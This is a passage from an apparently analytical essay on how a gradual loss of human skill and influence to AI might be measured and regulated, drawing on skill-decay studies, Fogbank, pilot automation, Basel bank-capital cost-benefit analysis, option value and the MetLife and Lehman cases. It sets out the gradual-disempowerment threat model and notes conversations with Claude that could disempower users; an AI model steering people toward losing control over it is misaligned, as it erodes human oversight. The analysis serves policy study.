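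Relearning takes persistence, which AI might also reduce. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems with AI and then lost it without warning. They skipped 20 percent of the last three problems, compared with 11 percent for people who had worked alone throughout. A larger repeat, which corrected a flaw in how the first experiment excluded participants, found a smaller difference in skipping that could have been chance. It again found that people solved fewer problems after losing AI, 71 percent compared with 77 percent for those who had worked without it. The researchers measured these effects within minutes, among online workers whose pay did not depend on their answers, so the results may reflect a passing mood more than a lasting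 change.

Few studies test people again days or weeks after they use AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a trial by Barcaui that gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI raised test scores and that part of the gain remained a week later. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, mentions a field study in which inexperienced employees seemed to keep what they had learned with AI.

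These results conflict less than they appear to, because people used AI in different ways. Fan finds that people tend to learn more when they do more of the thinking themselves, but that no study yet supports a claim about a whole population. None of these trials measured a loss of skill, had people resume practising without AI, and then tested them again. Researchers could do this by testing doctors' unaided performance before AI is introduced, while they use it routinely, and several times after it is removed.

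Never-skilling, where people never learn a skill in the first place, may matter more for recovery than the size of any single test result. Fan notes that society has recovered from technological change mainly through education. When machines displaced workers, the next generation learned the skills the new economy needed. Students now hand some of the learning itself to AI. Nearly half of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude consisted of an instruction and a result, with little further engagement. Nobody knows how much these students learned. If they learned little, society would lose some skills and also some of its ability to replace them.

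### How institutions recovered lost knowledge

An institution can lose knowledge when staff leave, even if no one forgets anything. The United States had this problem with Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. Around 2000 the government needed more to refurbish old warheads, but it had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

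Engineers built a new plant to make Fogbank and tried to repeat the old process, but the product was wrong. They eventually discovered that Fogbank needed an impurity in the original raw material, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered. According to Congress's auditors, the government spent $69 million on the production problems, which delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year.

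Better records would have helped, but they could not have included a fact that nobody knew. A benefits office's manual could have a similar gap. It may list the rules for every claim but omit the clerks' habit of telephoning when an address looks odd, because nobody thought of the calls as part of the process. The office might also lack the advantages the Fogbank engineers had: a large budget, a clear test of success, and old warheads that stayed in service while they worked.

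Airlines never completely lost the skill of manual flying. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without the usual displays. This is a warning for offices, where most work is mental.

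Pilots can recover lost ability more easily than the makers of Fogbank could, because pilots learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation, and airlines still have instructors and simulators. The American aviation regulator advises pilots to keep flying by hand. If a profession trained newcomers only to supervise automation, it would eventually have no one who could teach them to do the work themselves.

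Suppose the members of a profession are evenly spread between the ages of 25 and 65, and it stops training newcomers in unaided work. A quarter of those who know how to do it will have retired after 10 years, half after 20, and all after 40. The capacity would probably be lost sooner, because the remaining experts will be out of practice and some will have changed jobs. Fogbank's makers had nearly all left within about a decade. While some experts remain, a government can restart training at a cost. Once they are gone, it would have to rediscover how to do the work, as the Fogbank engineers did, and might not finish in time.

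Lost capacity also becomes harder to recover as AI gets cheaper, because a minister who wants to train clerks again has more trouble defending the budget. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power.

### Skills that nobody misses

Most lost skills do no harm. Few drivers can shoe a horse, for example, and regulators don't require them to learn. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, recalls worrying that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that "now, 15, 20 years later, they don't need to open the belly," because the technology has improved enough for surgeons to deal with many of those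 complications without open surgery.

A good argument against preserving every skill is that practice takes time doctors could spend on patients, and a rule protecting unaided work everywhere would keep people doing jobs that AI does better. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, quotes the information scientist Kevin Crowston, who hopes people will think about which skills to keep and which to hand over. Chehade also says that doctors have to work towards solutions of this kind.

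An old skill still has value if its replacement could fail when people most need it. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in the late 1990s, when GPS had made it look obsolete. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might attack GPS in a war. This was fairly easy because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it.

Chehade's example also leaves out the skill of noticing that the replacement has gone wrong. Surgeons who operate through a small incision can still tell when an operation is going badly. Someone who only approves an AI system's decisions may lose that ability, and the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind in finding errors. A second AI system might check the first better than any person could, but even with more accurate systems, people would still need to understand enough to judge whether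 both were pursuing the aims people had set.

The argument also does not cover reasoning, the patience to stay with a hard problem, or other abilities that people use to learn new skills. Surgeons could replace one technique with another because they still knew how to learn. The argument depends, too, on people being able to reverse a change they regret. The Navy could reinstate a course because its officers still had the authority to decide what their students learned.

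### Political influence

Having little political influence now is different from having lost it for good. Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to distinguish them. H is how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for a great deal. Q is the probability that people will avoid permanently losing their influence, given that some dangerous process has occurred.

Either quantity can be low while the other is high. Under martial law in 1982, Poles had very little influence over their government, so H was low, but Q was high. In June 1989 they voted against the Communists in almost every seat the opposition could contest, and the party soon lost control of the government. A rich democracy could have the reverse problem. Its people might still decide elections and get the laws they want, which would keep H high. A regulator who tracked only current influence would then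 miss a fall in Q that came from the state needing fewer of them each year as workers and taxpayers.

A long period without recovery does not prove that a loss is permanent either. Spain held free elections in 1977, after Francisco Franco had ruled from 1939 until 1975. An observer in 1970 could have wrongly taken three decades without free elections as proof that democracy would never return. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that anyone who calls a loss permanent needs to explain why every realistic route to recovery will stay closed.

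The argument for gradual disempowerment offers such an explanation, and the Polish case illustrates it. In August 1980, strikes in shipyards and other workplaces forced the government to accept Solidarity, an independent trade union. The government imposed martial law the next year and later banned the union, but new strikes in 1988 helped push it into the talks that led to the election. Other causes mattered, including a failing economy and a Soviet leadership unwilling to intervene. Still, the strikes worked because the government needed the strikers to produce coal and ships, and AI and robots could have replaced them.

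People who have lost influence might still be able to regain it. Rulers quarrel among themselves, and a losing faction may seek public support even if nobody needs the public's labour. Foreign governments can apply pressure if their own citizens still have some influence. These possibilities make permanent disempowerment less certain than Kulveit and colleagues' argument might suggest, but they protect people less than being needed does, because each depends on somebody else's choices.

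Delegation alone does not close any of these routes. As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, people routinely hand over decisions while keeping the power to change the aims, challenge the results or take the decisions back. A regulator can test for these powers without knowing whether their loss would be permanent. For example, it could ask when a ministry last overruled its AI system, who could order the change, and whether staff managed to carry it out.

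## Justifying rules when the harm is not monetary

If a government requires a ministry to keep staff who can overrule its AI system, the ministry has to pay them every year and will ask what it gets in return. Bank regulators faced the same question after the financial crisis, when they wanted banks to hold much more capital, and they answered it by estimating the rule's effect on economic output.

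### The case for higher bank capital

The Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) sets the value of having fewer crises against the cost of dearer credit:

Net benefit per year = (fall in annual probability of a crisis × cost of a crisis) − output lost to dearer credit

Banking crises had happened about once every 20 to 25 years in a typical country, an annual probability of 4 to 5 percent. The Committee took the cost of a crisis from existing research. The median loss was 19 percent of a year's output in studies that assumed the economy would eventually return to its old path, 158 percent in studies that allowed for permanent damage, and 63 percent across all comparable studies.

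A crisis can cost this much because its effects last. If output stays 3 percent lower permanently and future losses are discounted at 5 percent a year, the losses add up to 3 × 21 = 63 percent of a year's output. Cutting the annual probability of a crisis by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × 63, or about 0.6 percent of output a year. The Committee compares this to a museum that pays for guards every year to lower that year's chance of a theft that could do permanent damage.

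Credit becomes more expensive because banks have to replace some of their debt with shares, which cost them more. The Committee assumed that shareholders would still expect a return of about 15 percent and that banks would pass the whole cost on to borrowers. Under these assumptions, one more percentage point of capital would raise loan rates by 0.13 percentage points. Across 13 economic models, the median fall in output was 0.09 percent.

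The table shows the results for several capital ratios, starting from the pre-reform average of 7 percent. Benefits and costs are percentages of yearly output.

| Capital ratio | Annual probability of a crisis | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit | Net benefit if crises do no permanent damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 3.0% | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 1.98 | 0.27 | 1.71 | 0.33 |
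| 13% | 0.5% | 2.50 | 0.54 | 1.96 | 0.21 |
| 15% | 0.3% | 2.64 | 0.72 | 1.92 | 0.08 |

Each extra point of capital costs the same, but the first points prevent the most crises. The net benefit therefore peaks at a capital ratio of 13 percent if a crisis costs 63 percent of output, and at 10 percent if it costs 19 percent.

The Basel Committee's *The costs and benefits of bank capital* (2019) compares these figures with eight later studies. The 63 percent is near the middle of the later estimates, and the 0.09 percent is reasonably consistent with them. But the 2010 study probably overstated what capital costs banks, because it ignored the lower return on safer shares that Hanson and colleagues describe. In most later studies that estimate this effect, it cancels about half of the extra cost. The best capital ratio is probably similar to the 2010 estimate or higher.

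The review also questions whether capital helps mainly by preventing crises. Using their long-run database, Òscar Jordà and colleagues found that well-capitalised banking systems had crises about as often as others but recovered better. In the review's own analysis of these data, each extra percentage point of capital was associated with output growth 0.18 percentage points a year higher over the five years after a crisis began. The 2010 study counted only the benefit of preventing crises, so its answer may be sensible even though part of the reasoning behind it was wrong.

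Regulators still use the method. In its latest review, the Bank of England weighed the same costs and benefits and lowered its benchmark for banks' Tier 1 capital from 14 percent of risk-weighted assets to about 13 percent.

### Guesswork in the financial figures

Coates (2015), a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* that nobody can reliably estimate the costs and benefits of financial rules. He examined six rules, including the new capital requirements, and concluded that their effects could only be "guesstimated".

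In the studies that the Basel Committee used, the average cost of a crisis ranges from 16 to 302 percent of a year's output. The results depend on what counts as a crisis, and one researcher lists about 160 while another lists 23. They also depend on a political forecast of how governments will respond to the next crisis. Estimates of how often crises happen also differ. The Committee used 4.5 percent a year for every country, while a study for the British regulator put the annual probability at 0.7 percent in Germany and 21.7 percent in Britain.

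These ranges weaken some conclusions more than others. Moving from 7 to 8 percent capital cuts the annual probability of a crisis by about 1.5 points. That is worth 0.24 percent of output a year if a crisis costs 16 percent of annual output, and 4.5 percent if it costs 302 percent. Both values are well above the 0.09 percent that the increase costs. Moving from 10 to 11 percent cuts the probability by only 0.4 points, which is worth between 0.06 and 1.2 percent, so at the low estimate the increase would cost more than it is worth. If the Committee is roughly right about how capital affects the probability of a crisis, its figures are good enough to show that banks had too little capital in 2007, but not to determine how much is enough.

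Coates wants regulators to keep weighing costs and benefits but objects to courts requiring numbers, because an agency can then hide its judgements inside a model. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl reply in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulations* (2015) that Coates exaggerates the difficulty of quantification and that the uncertainty is a reason for more research. Cochrane explains in *Challenges for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2014) why more research may not be enough. An environmental rule usually deals with a simple action, such as releasing a pollutant, whereas the effects of a financial rule depend on how people, markets and politicians react to it. The effects of a rule on delegation to AI would depend on similar reactions.

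### Output can rise while influence falls

The Basel formula measures harm as lost output, so better data would not make it work for gradual disempowerment. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence while the economy grows quickly.

Suppose handing most decisions to AI would permanently raise output by 10 percent. At the Committee's discount rate, that increase is worth 10 × 21 = 210 percent of a year's output. A rule that cut the annual probability of the handover by one percentage point would therefore have a calculated benefit of minus 2.1 percent of output a year, before compliance costs. The formula counts the harm the rule is meant to prevent as a gain, and the faster the AI economy grows, the worse the rule looks.

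Kulveit and colleagues expect that almost all economic activity could eventually serve AI operations, such as building huge computing centres for purposes that mean nothing to people. A new computing centre would add as much to GDP as new homes of equal value.

A regulator could measure household consumption instead of GDP. This would detect the harsher outcome, in which people can no longer afford necessities, but not the milder one, in which households consume more than ever.

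Output is an incomplete measure of harm in finance too. The Basel Committee's 2019 review acknowledges that it leaves out political instability and people's dislike of uncertain incomes. But a banking crisis usually increases both instability and income uncertainty while lowering output, so a regulator who looks only at output will underestimate the harm but still know which way to act. Disempowerment, by contrast, can reduce people's influence while output rises.

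### Whether losing relative power is a harm

Some people doubt that losing relative power is bad. Europe's aristocracy lost much of its power as countries industrialised, and few people regret it. The economy was growing, so many aristocrats stayed rich, and most other people eventually became much better off. In an economy run mostly by AI, people could likewise live on land, shares and savings, as many pensioners do now. They would be weak compared with all the AI systems together, but the law already protects individuals, each of whom is weak compared with the rest of humanity. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, their gains should count too.

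This objection is right that a smaller share need not make anyone poorer. Suppose people own 90 percent of all capital and it grows by 3 percent a year, while the capital that AI systems control grows by 8 percent. After 50 years people are more than four times as rich but own only 46 percent of the total. After 100 years they are 19 times as rich and own 7 percent. They may live very well, unless they have to bid against the owners of the other 93 percent for land and energy. They could also let AI manage their capital and earn the higher return, though they would then be delegating even more to AI.

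The comparison with the aristocracy is weaker on protection, because aristocrats lost power to other people. Kulveit and colleagues stress that even the worst past societies needed people, which left people some influence. Landowners who lost their political privileges could still work and vote, and the judges who upheld their property rights usually had property of their own. Pensioners have similar protection, since most voters expect to be old one day. No legal system has yet had to protect people whom the economy and the state did not need. Losing power can go badly even when the new rulers are human, as it did for Russia's nobles after 1917.

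The objection that people may reasonably be content with a smaller share of all decisions still matters for how a regulator should justify a rule. It applies to a rule meant to preserve that share. A rule that preserves people's power to change course is easier to defend, because even those content with a smaller role would need that power if the arrangement went wrong.

### Willingness to pay, rights and minimum standards

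Economists often value things that have no market price by asking what people would pay for them. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, a survey for the state of Alaska found that the median American household would pay about $31 to prevent another such spill, or $2.8 billion for the whole country. A regulator could likewise ask what people would pay to keep their influence over a government that uses AI.

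The answers would be hard to use. What people can pay depends on their income, which disempowerment may reduce. If households would give up 1 percent of their income to keep their influence, that influence would be valued at $500 a year for a household earning $50,000 and $200 for one earning $20,000, although the poorer household may need it more. Each person's influence on a government is also tiny, so people may offer very little for it even if they would hate to see everyone lose it. And people may not notice what they are losing, like the Claude users who gave above-average ratings to conversations that could disempower them.

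A rule that protects a right can be justified without putting a price on the harm. The law does not let people sell their votes, even if buyer and seller would both gain. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rights side constraints, because they limit how people may pursue their goals instead of being one more goal to weigh. European data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine.

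Such a right protects each person in each case, but clerks could satisfy it by approving every recommendation while the country as a whole lost the ability to decide differently. Rights can also conflict. A claimant who waits months for a human decision might prefer a quick one from a machine.

A safe minimum standard is closer to what a regulator needs. The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the idea in 1952 for natural resources that people could permanently use up. Under this standard, society should keep enough of a species, for example, to let it recover, unless the cost is unacceptably high. The regulator has to decide whether the cost is acceptable, but does not have to put a value on the species. American law on endangered species works in a similar way. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to save a small fish, and the following year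 Congress exempted the dam.

For AI, the standard could require an office to keep enough trained staff to rebuild its capacity. In the earlier example of an office with 1,000 claims a week, 12 clerks could train the rest in one round, while two clerks needed three rounds. If a clerk costs $50,000 a year, the ten extra clerks cost $500,000, or a little under $10 a claim. A minister can judge whether this is too much without knowing what human influence is worth in dollars. The minister still has to decide which offices need the standard and how quickly they should be able to recover, which takes much of the same judgement that putting a price on human influence would have hidden.

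### The value of waiting

Irreversibility is another reason for caution. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build in a wild valley. A developer who waits can still build next year, but a built-up valley is hard to turn back into wilderness. If people will know more next year about what the valley is worth, keeping it wild has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this option value or quasi-option value.

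Suppose a government can delegate a large set of decisions to AI now, and could not undo the delegation later. It would gain 10 immediately. Later, the delegation would turn out either well (worth 20, with probability 0.8) or badly (worth −60, with probability 0.2). The government could instead wait to decide until it knew which outcome to expect.

| Choice | Gain now | Later, if it goes well | Later, if it goes badly | Expected total |
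|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate now | 10 | 20 | −60 | 10 + 16 − 12 = 14 |
| Never delegate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then delegate only if it will go well | 0 | 20 | 0 | 16 |

A government that compared only the first two choices would delegate now. Waiting is better because it loses 10 but avoids an expected loss of 12.

Four assumptions produce this result. The first is that delegation is irreversible. If the government could take the decisions back as soon as it learned that they would go badly, delegating now would be worth 26. The evidence on lost skills suggests that recovery is often possible but slow.

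The second is that waiting reveals whether the system is good. If the government learned nothing by waiting, delegating later would be worth only 4, so it should delegate now. If it had a test that never rejected a good system but sometimes missed a bad one, waiting would be worthwhile only if the test caught more than 83 percent of bad systems.

The decision also depends on the numbers. The government should not wait if the probability of a bad outcome is below one in six or the immediate gain is above 12. Competition between countries could raise that gain by increasing what a country loses by waiting.

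The last assumption is that later results count as much as immediate ones. If later results are instead discounted at the Basel study's 5 percent rate, waiting is better only if the answer arrives within about 3.7 years.

Governments may learn little about delegation until somebody tries it, in which case they could start with a tenth of their offices. This would gain 1 now and, if it went badly, lose 6 instead of 60. If it went well, all the offices would delegate and the government would gain the full 20. The expected total is 1 + 16 − 1.2 = 15.8, nearly as much as from waiting for a perfect answer. Although a trial in a few offices can show whether clerks lose their skills, it can't show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens, because the rest of the state would still need them.

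The example also shows why the government might need a rule. Suppose a company gets the same gains from delegating but bears only a quarter of the loss, so its bad outcome is −15. Delegating now is worth 10 + 16 − 3 = 23 to the company, and waiting is worth 16. The company will therefore delegate now, although society would do better if it waited.

Using option value still requires someone to choose a value for the bad outcome, here −60, but the estimate can be rough. Anyone who thinks the outcome is worse than −50 and accepts the other assumptions should prefer to wait.

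### What a court may ask for

A regulator may have to defend its reasons before a judge, as American officials did after they designated the insurer MetLife for stricter supervision. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council designate a financial company in this way if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The Council voted 9 to 1 in December 2014 to designate MetLife, the largest American life insurer. A federal judge cancelled the designation in March 2016, for reasons given in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016).

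Judge Collyer found that the Council had departed from its own guidance in two ways. It had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and looked at the consequences. It had also defined a threat to stability as one severe enough to do significant damage to the economy, but it mostly added up what others had at stake, such as $30.6 billion in one kind of MetLife-backed security, and stated that the holders "could sustain losses". Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". The Council had not estimated those losses and had refused to subtract the collateral that would have reduced them.

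The Council had also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife, arguing that the law did not require this. The judge relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not ignore cost when deciding whether regulating power plants was "appropriate". MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs might make it more likely to get into trouble, and the Council had no answer to that argument.

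According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016), the government said it would appeal the ruling. It dropped its appeal in 2018, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. The Council promised in 2019 to weigh costs and benefits before designating a company, but withdrew that promise in 2023.

An AI regulator could easily repeat the Council's mistakes. Suppose it designated an AI supplier because 3,000 public offices used its models. The supplier's lawyers would ask how many of those offices could not work without the models, what would happen to the people they serve, and how likely this was. The regulator could not answer any of these questions with a count of users, but test results from the offices would let it answer the first and help it with the second. It would also be wise not to issue guidance that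 promises an estimate it can't make, such as the probability of permanent disempowerment.

A regulator still does not have to put a price on influence. In *Michigan v. EPA* the Supreme Court said it was not requiring a formal analysis that gave every advantage and disadvantage a monetary value. The regulator does have to consider the costs and explain why the benefits justify them. A safe minimum standard could meet that requirement if the regulator stated what it would cost each office.

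Courts have been inconsistent about whether regulators must quantify a rule's effects. Coates describes a 2011 case in which an appeals court faulted the American securities regulator for not doing so. In 2013 another judge did not require numbers for a rule about minerals from war zones in central Africa, because Congress had ordered the regulator to write the rule and its purpose was humanitarian. A legislature that wants to protect human influence could likewise order the regulator to set minimum standards and state the purpose in the law.

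## Whether finance's advantages are overstated

The officials who lost to MetLife had dollar figures for what other firms stood to lose, which an AI regulator would lack, and they still could not estimate the damage. Financial supervisors have often mismeasured risk, overlooked large exposures and improvised rescues. If finance gets by with such imperfect tools, AI's disadvantages may matter less than they seem to. Much depends on which gaps between the two fields would narrow with better data and which would remain however much data a regulator collected.

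### The same loans, different risk weights

The risk weights in the 1988 Basel accord were crude but few and simple. From 1996 regulators let banks use their own statistical models for trading risks, and Basel II extended this to loans. An approved bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and how much of the loan the bank would then lose, and a formula turns these estimates into a risk weight. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech, the Bank of England economists Haldane and Madouros estimate that a large bank's models could easily contain several million parameters. A typical model of loan losses relies on 20 to 30 years of data, and a model of trading losses may use less than five years.

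For the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), fifteen large banks calculated risk-weighted assets for the same hypothetical trading portfolio. The highest and lowest results were far apart, although most of the positions were simple. About a quarter of the variation came from multipliers that supervisors applied to banks' results, and supervisors typically did not disclose such decisions about individual banks. A follow-up by the Basel Committee (2013) still found significant variation with more realistic and complex positions.

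The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 banks assessed the same borrowers in ordinary lending. It concluded that differences in banks' methods could move an outlier's capital ratio up to 2 percentage points above or below a 10 percent benchmark. Of two banks with identical loans and capital, one could therefore report a ratio of 8 percent, the regulatory minimum, while the other reported 12 percent.

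The same study contains the best defence of risk weights. The banks ranked borrowers in much the same order and disagreed mainly about how risky the whole group was. Most of the variation in average risk weights between banks came from real differences in what they owned. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) adds that 22 of the 32 banks would have been within one point of the benchmark. Risk weights were therefore unreliable for comparing two particular banks but still contained a good deal of information.

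### When a simpler ratio predicted better

For the banks that the Basel rules were mainly designed for, the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without adjusting for risk, would have been a better guide to failure than the risk-weighted capital ratio. Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of these 37 were not significantly different from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

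The result reversed among 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not predict it reliably. One possible reason is that risk weights work better for simple banks. Another is that American banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which may have led them to buy riskier assets, and only the risk-weighted ratio would reflect that risk. In a study of 417 bank failures between 2008 and 2012, Yang also found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better for large banks, while both ratios helped predict it for small ones.

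The usual objection to a leverage rule is that if every asset needs the same capital, a bank has reason to choose the assets that pay most, which tend to be the riskiest. Grill, Lang and Smith tested this in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, using a theoretical model and data on European banks. They found that banks take slightly more risk under a leverage rule, but that the extra capital more than makes up for it. Basel III combines several requirements, each aimed at a different weakness (Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues, 2021).

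An experiment by Haldane and Madouros gives designers of composite scores for AI a reason for caution. They tried to predict bank failures from five indicators, including capital, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted the model to random samples of 100 banks, it did worse than assuming that every bank had the average chance of failing. With 1,000 banks it did better than that assumption, but still worse than a single measure of liquidity. Aikman et al. find that simple methods are more likely to do better than complex ones when data are scarce and extreme events are common. Both conditions apply to AI. A formula that multiplies compute, autonomy and reach may therefore be a worse guide than one of them alone, even if it looks more complete.

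### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on its main fix for risk weights, the output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. In an example that Arnal and Lannoo take from the Committee, a bank's own methods give risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard weights give 140. The floor is 72.5 percent of 140, or 101.5, so the bank has to use that figure. The table adds the assumption that the bank has capital of 8.

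| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed at 8% | The bank's reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own methods | 76 | 6.08 | 10.5% |
| Own methods with the floor | 101.5 | 8.12 | 7.9% |
| Standard weights | 140 | 11.2 | 5.7% |

The bank passes comfortably on its own methods and narrowly fails once the floor applies.

The repair has been slow. The European Union began applying the floor at 50 percent in 2025 and will raise it to 72.5 percent in 2030, though some temporary exceptions could last until the end of 2036. Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply them from 2027, according to Eurofi (2026). In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would instead stop the largest banks from using their own models for loans, while keeping models for trading. The Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize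 its rules at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

The output floor could also be weakened. European banks want this, and the European Commission asked in a 2026 consultation whether to change the 72.5 percent level or make the temporary exceptions permanent. Of the options compared in *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), permanent exceptions would cut capital requirements the most by 2033. Arnal and Lannoo oppose this because capital ratios would again depend too much on each bank's modelling choices. They point out that closer supervision has already been tried on a large scale. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed banks' models individually, made more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, but material differences between banks remained.

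Measures of AI capability are less precise than measures of bank capital, but the difference is one of degree. An outlier bank's methods can shift its capital ratio by a fifth, whereas figures for one AI model differed by a factor of four between the cautious and optimistic ends of Mehta's ranges. Fuller disclosure by the labs would narrow that gap, but it would not supply a unit for society's dependence on AI. Even with perfect records, a regulator would have no way to add together a pharmacy that can no longer check prescriptions and a ministry that can no longer decide claims. Regulators could agree on weights, as they did in Basel, but they could not check them in the same way. Loan losses in dollars eventually show whether a weight was too low, while no later total would show how many pharmacies the ministry should have counted for.

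### What Lehman's reports left out

Supervisors see much of what banks own and owe, but a bank can choose what its balance sheet looks like on the day it reports. In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back within days. Accountants treat this as a loan, so the securities stay on the firm's balance sheet. Lehman Brothers used an exception in deals it called Repo 105. According to the bankruptcy examiner, in passages reprinted by Institutional Investor, accounting rules allowed a firm to record a sale rather than a loan if the securities were worth at least 105 percent of the cash.

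Suppose a bank has assets of 100, debts of 95 and capital of 5, so its leverage (assets divided by capital) is 20. Just before the quarter ends, it hands over securities worth 10.5, receives 10 in cash and uses the cash to repay debt. It keeps a claim of 0.5 for the extra securities. Its assets are now 90 and its debts 85, so its leverage has fallen to 18. A few days later it borrows 10 to buy the securities back, and its leverage returns to 20.

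Valukas (2011), the examiner, gave the US Senate the amounts for three quarters in a row. The table also shows their effect on net leverage, which leaves out some low-risk assets.

| End of quarter | Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

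Lehman's leverage was falling by about as much as the bank reported, but Repo 105 made the level look lower than it was while investors were watching it closely.

Lehman's other figures looked healthy as well. *Tier 1 and Total Capital Ratios* (Callan, Yu and Vecchio, 2007), a set of staff emails, put its total capital ratio at 10.6 percent for October 2007, when the international minimum was 8 percent. On 10 September 2008 Lehman reported shareholders' equity of $28 billion, up from a year earlier. Two days later, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, experts from the biggest banks met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and could not agree whether Lehman was solvent. They disagreed about what its property and other assets were worth, which no reporting form could have settled. Lehman filed for bankruptcy the following Monday. Supervisors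 could also be misled without an accounting trick. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011, a few months before governments had to rescue it.

Banks have long tidied up their accounts for reporting day. Haldane and Madouros trace the American Call Report to 1869, when officials began calling for banks' figures on surprise dates to prevent this. The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal would make the biggest banks average some measures of their systemic importance over the year, so that they gain less from adjusting them in December. An AI regulator should expect similar behaviour. If a benefits office knows which week it will be tested on working without AI, it could borrow clerks from a neighbouring office, and both offices could pass with the same clerks. Surprise test dates would help prevent this too.

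In finance, though, somebody usually has a record of whatever the published accounts leave out. Valukas could reconstruct Lehman's deals to within $10 million because both Lehman and its counterparties had recorded them. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) makes a related point about 2008, when nobody had an overview of the market for bundled loans because the data sat in separate firms and agencies. Reporting trades to central databases has since helped.

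The gap in visibility between finance and AI is mostly a matter of degree, because offices could report or test for much of their own delegation to AI. A regulator could also learn something about private reliance on AI from volunteers.

### One crisis in 43 years

Finance also has a thinner record of past crises than its long databases suggest. Danielsson and Uthemann calculate from Laeven and Valencia's data that a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. At that rate, a supervisor might see only one in a whole career. The Basel Committee's 2010 study used an annual probability about twice as high.

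Pooling data from many countries gives more crises to study, but Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that the crises are alike enough to learn from. The details of each crisis are new, almost by definition, because supervisors would have acted if they had recognised them. It became clear only after the 2008 crisis that supervisors should have been watching data on subprime mortgages inside complicated securities. Banks also adapt to each reform, so a threshold that would have caught the last crisis may miss the next one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it for control.

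The indicators are also unreliable. In *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) compared the American credit gap as officials would have calculated it at the time with the gap calculated later. The revisions were as large as the gap, mostly because new data shifted the estimated trend. Suppose officials calculate a gap of 6 points, which corresponds to a buffer of 1.25 percent. A revision of that size could change the gap to 0, which would mean no buffer, or to 12, which would mean the maximum buffer of 2.5 percent.

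This criticism is weaker than it sounds because the Basel Committee checked its rule against past crises using the gap as officials would have seen it at the time, so the rule's record already reflects the errors. An indicator can give useful warnings even if it estimates the true trend poorly.

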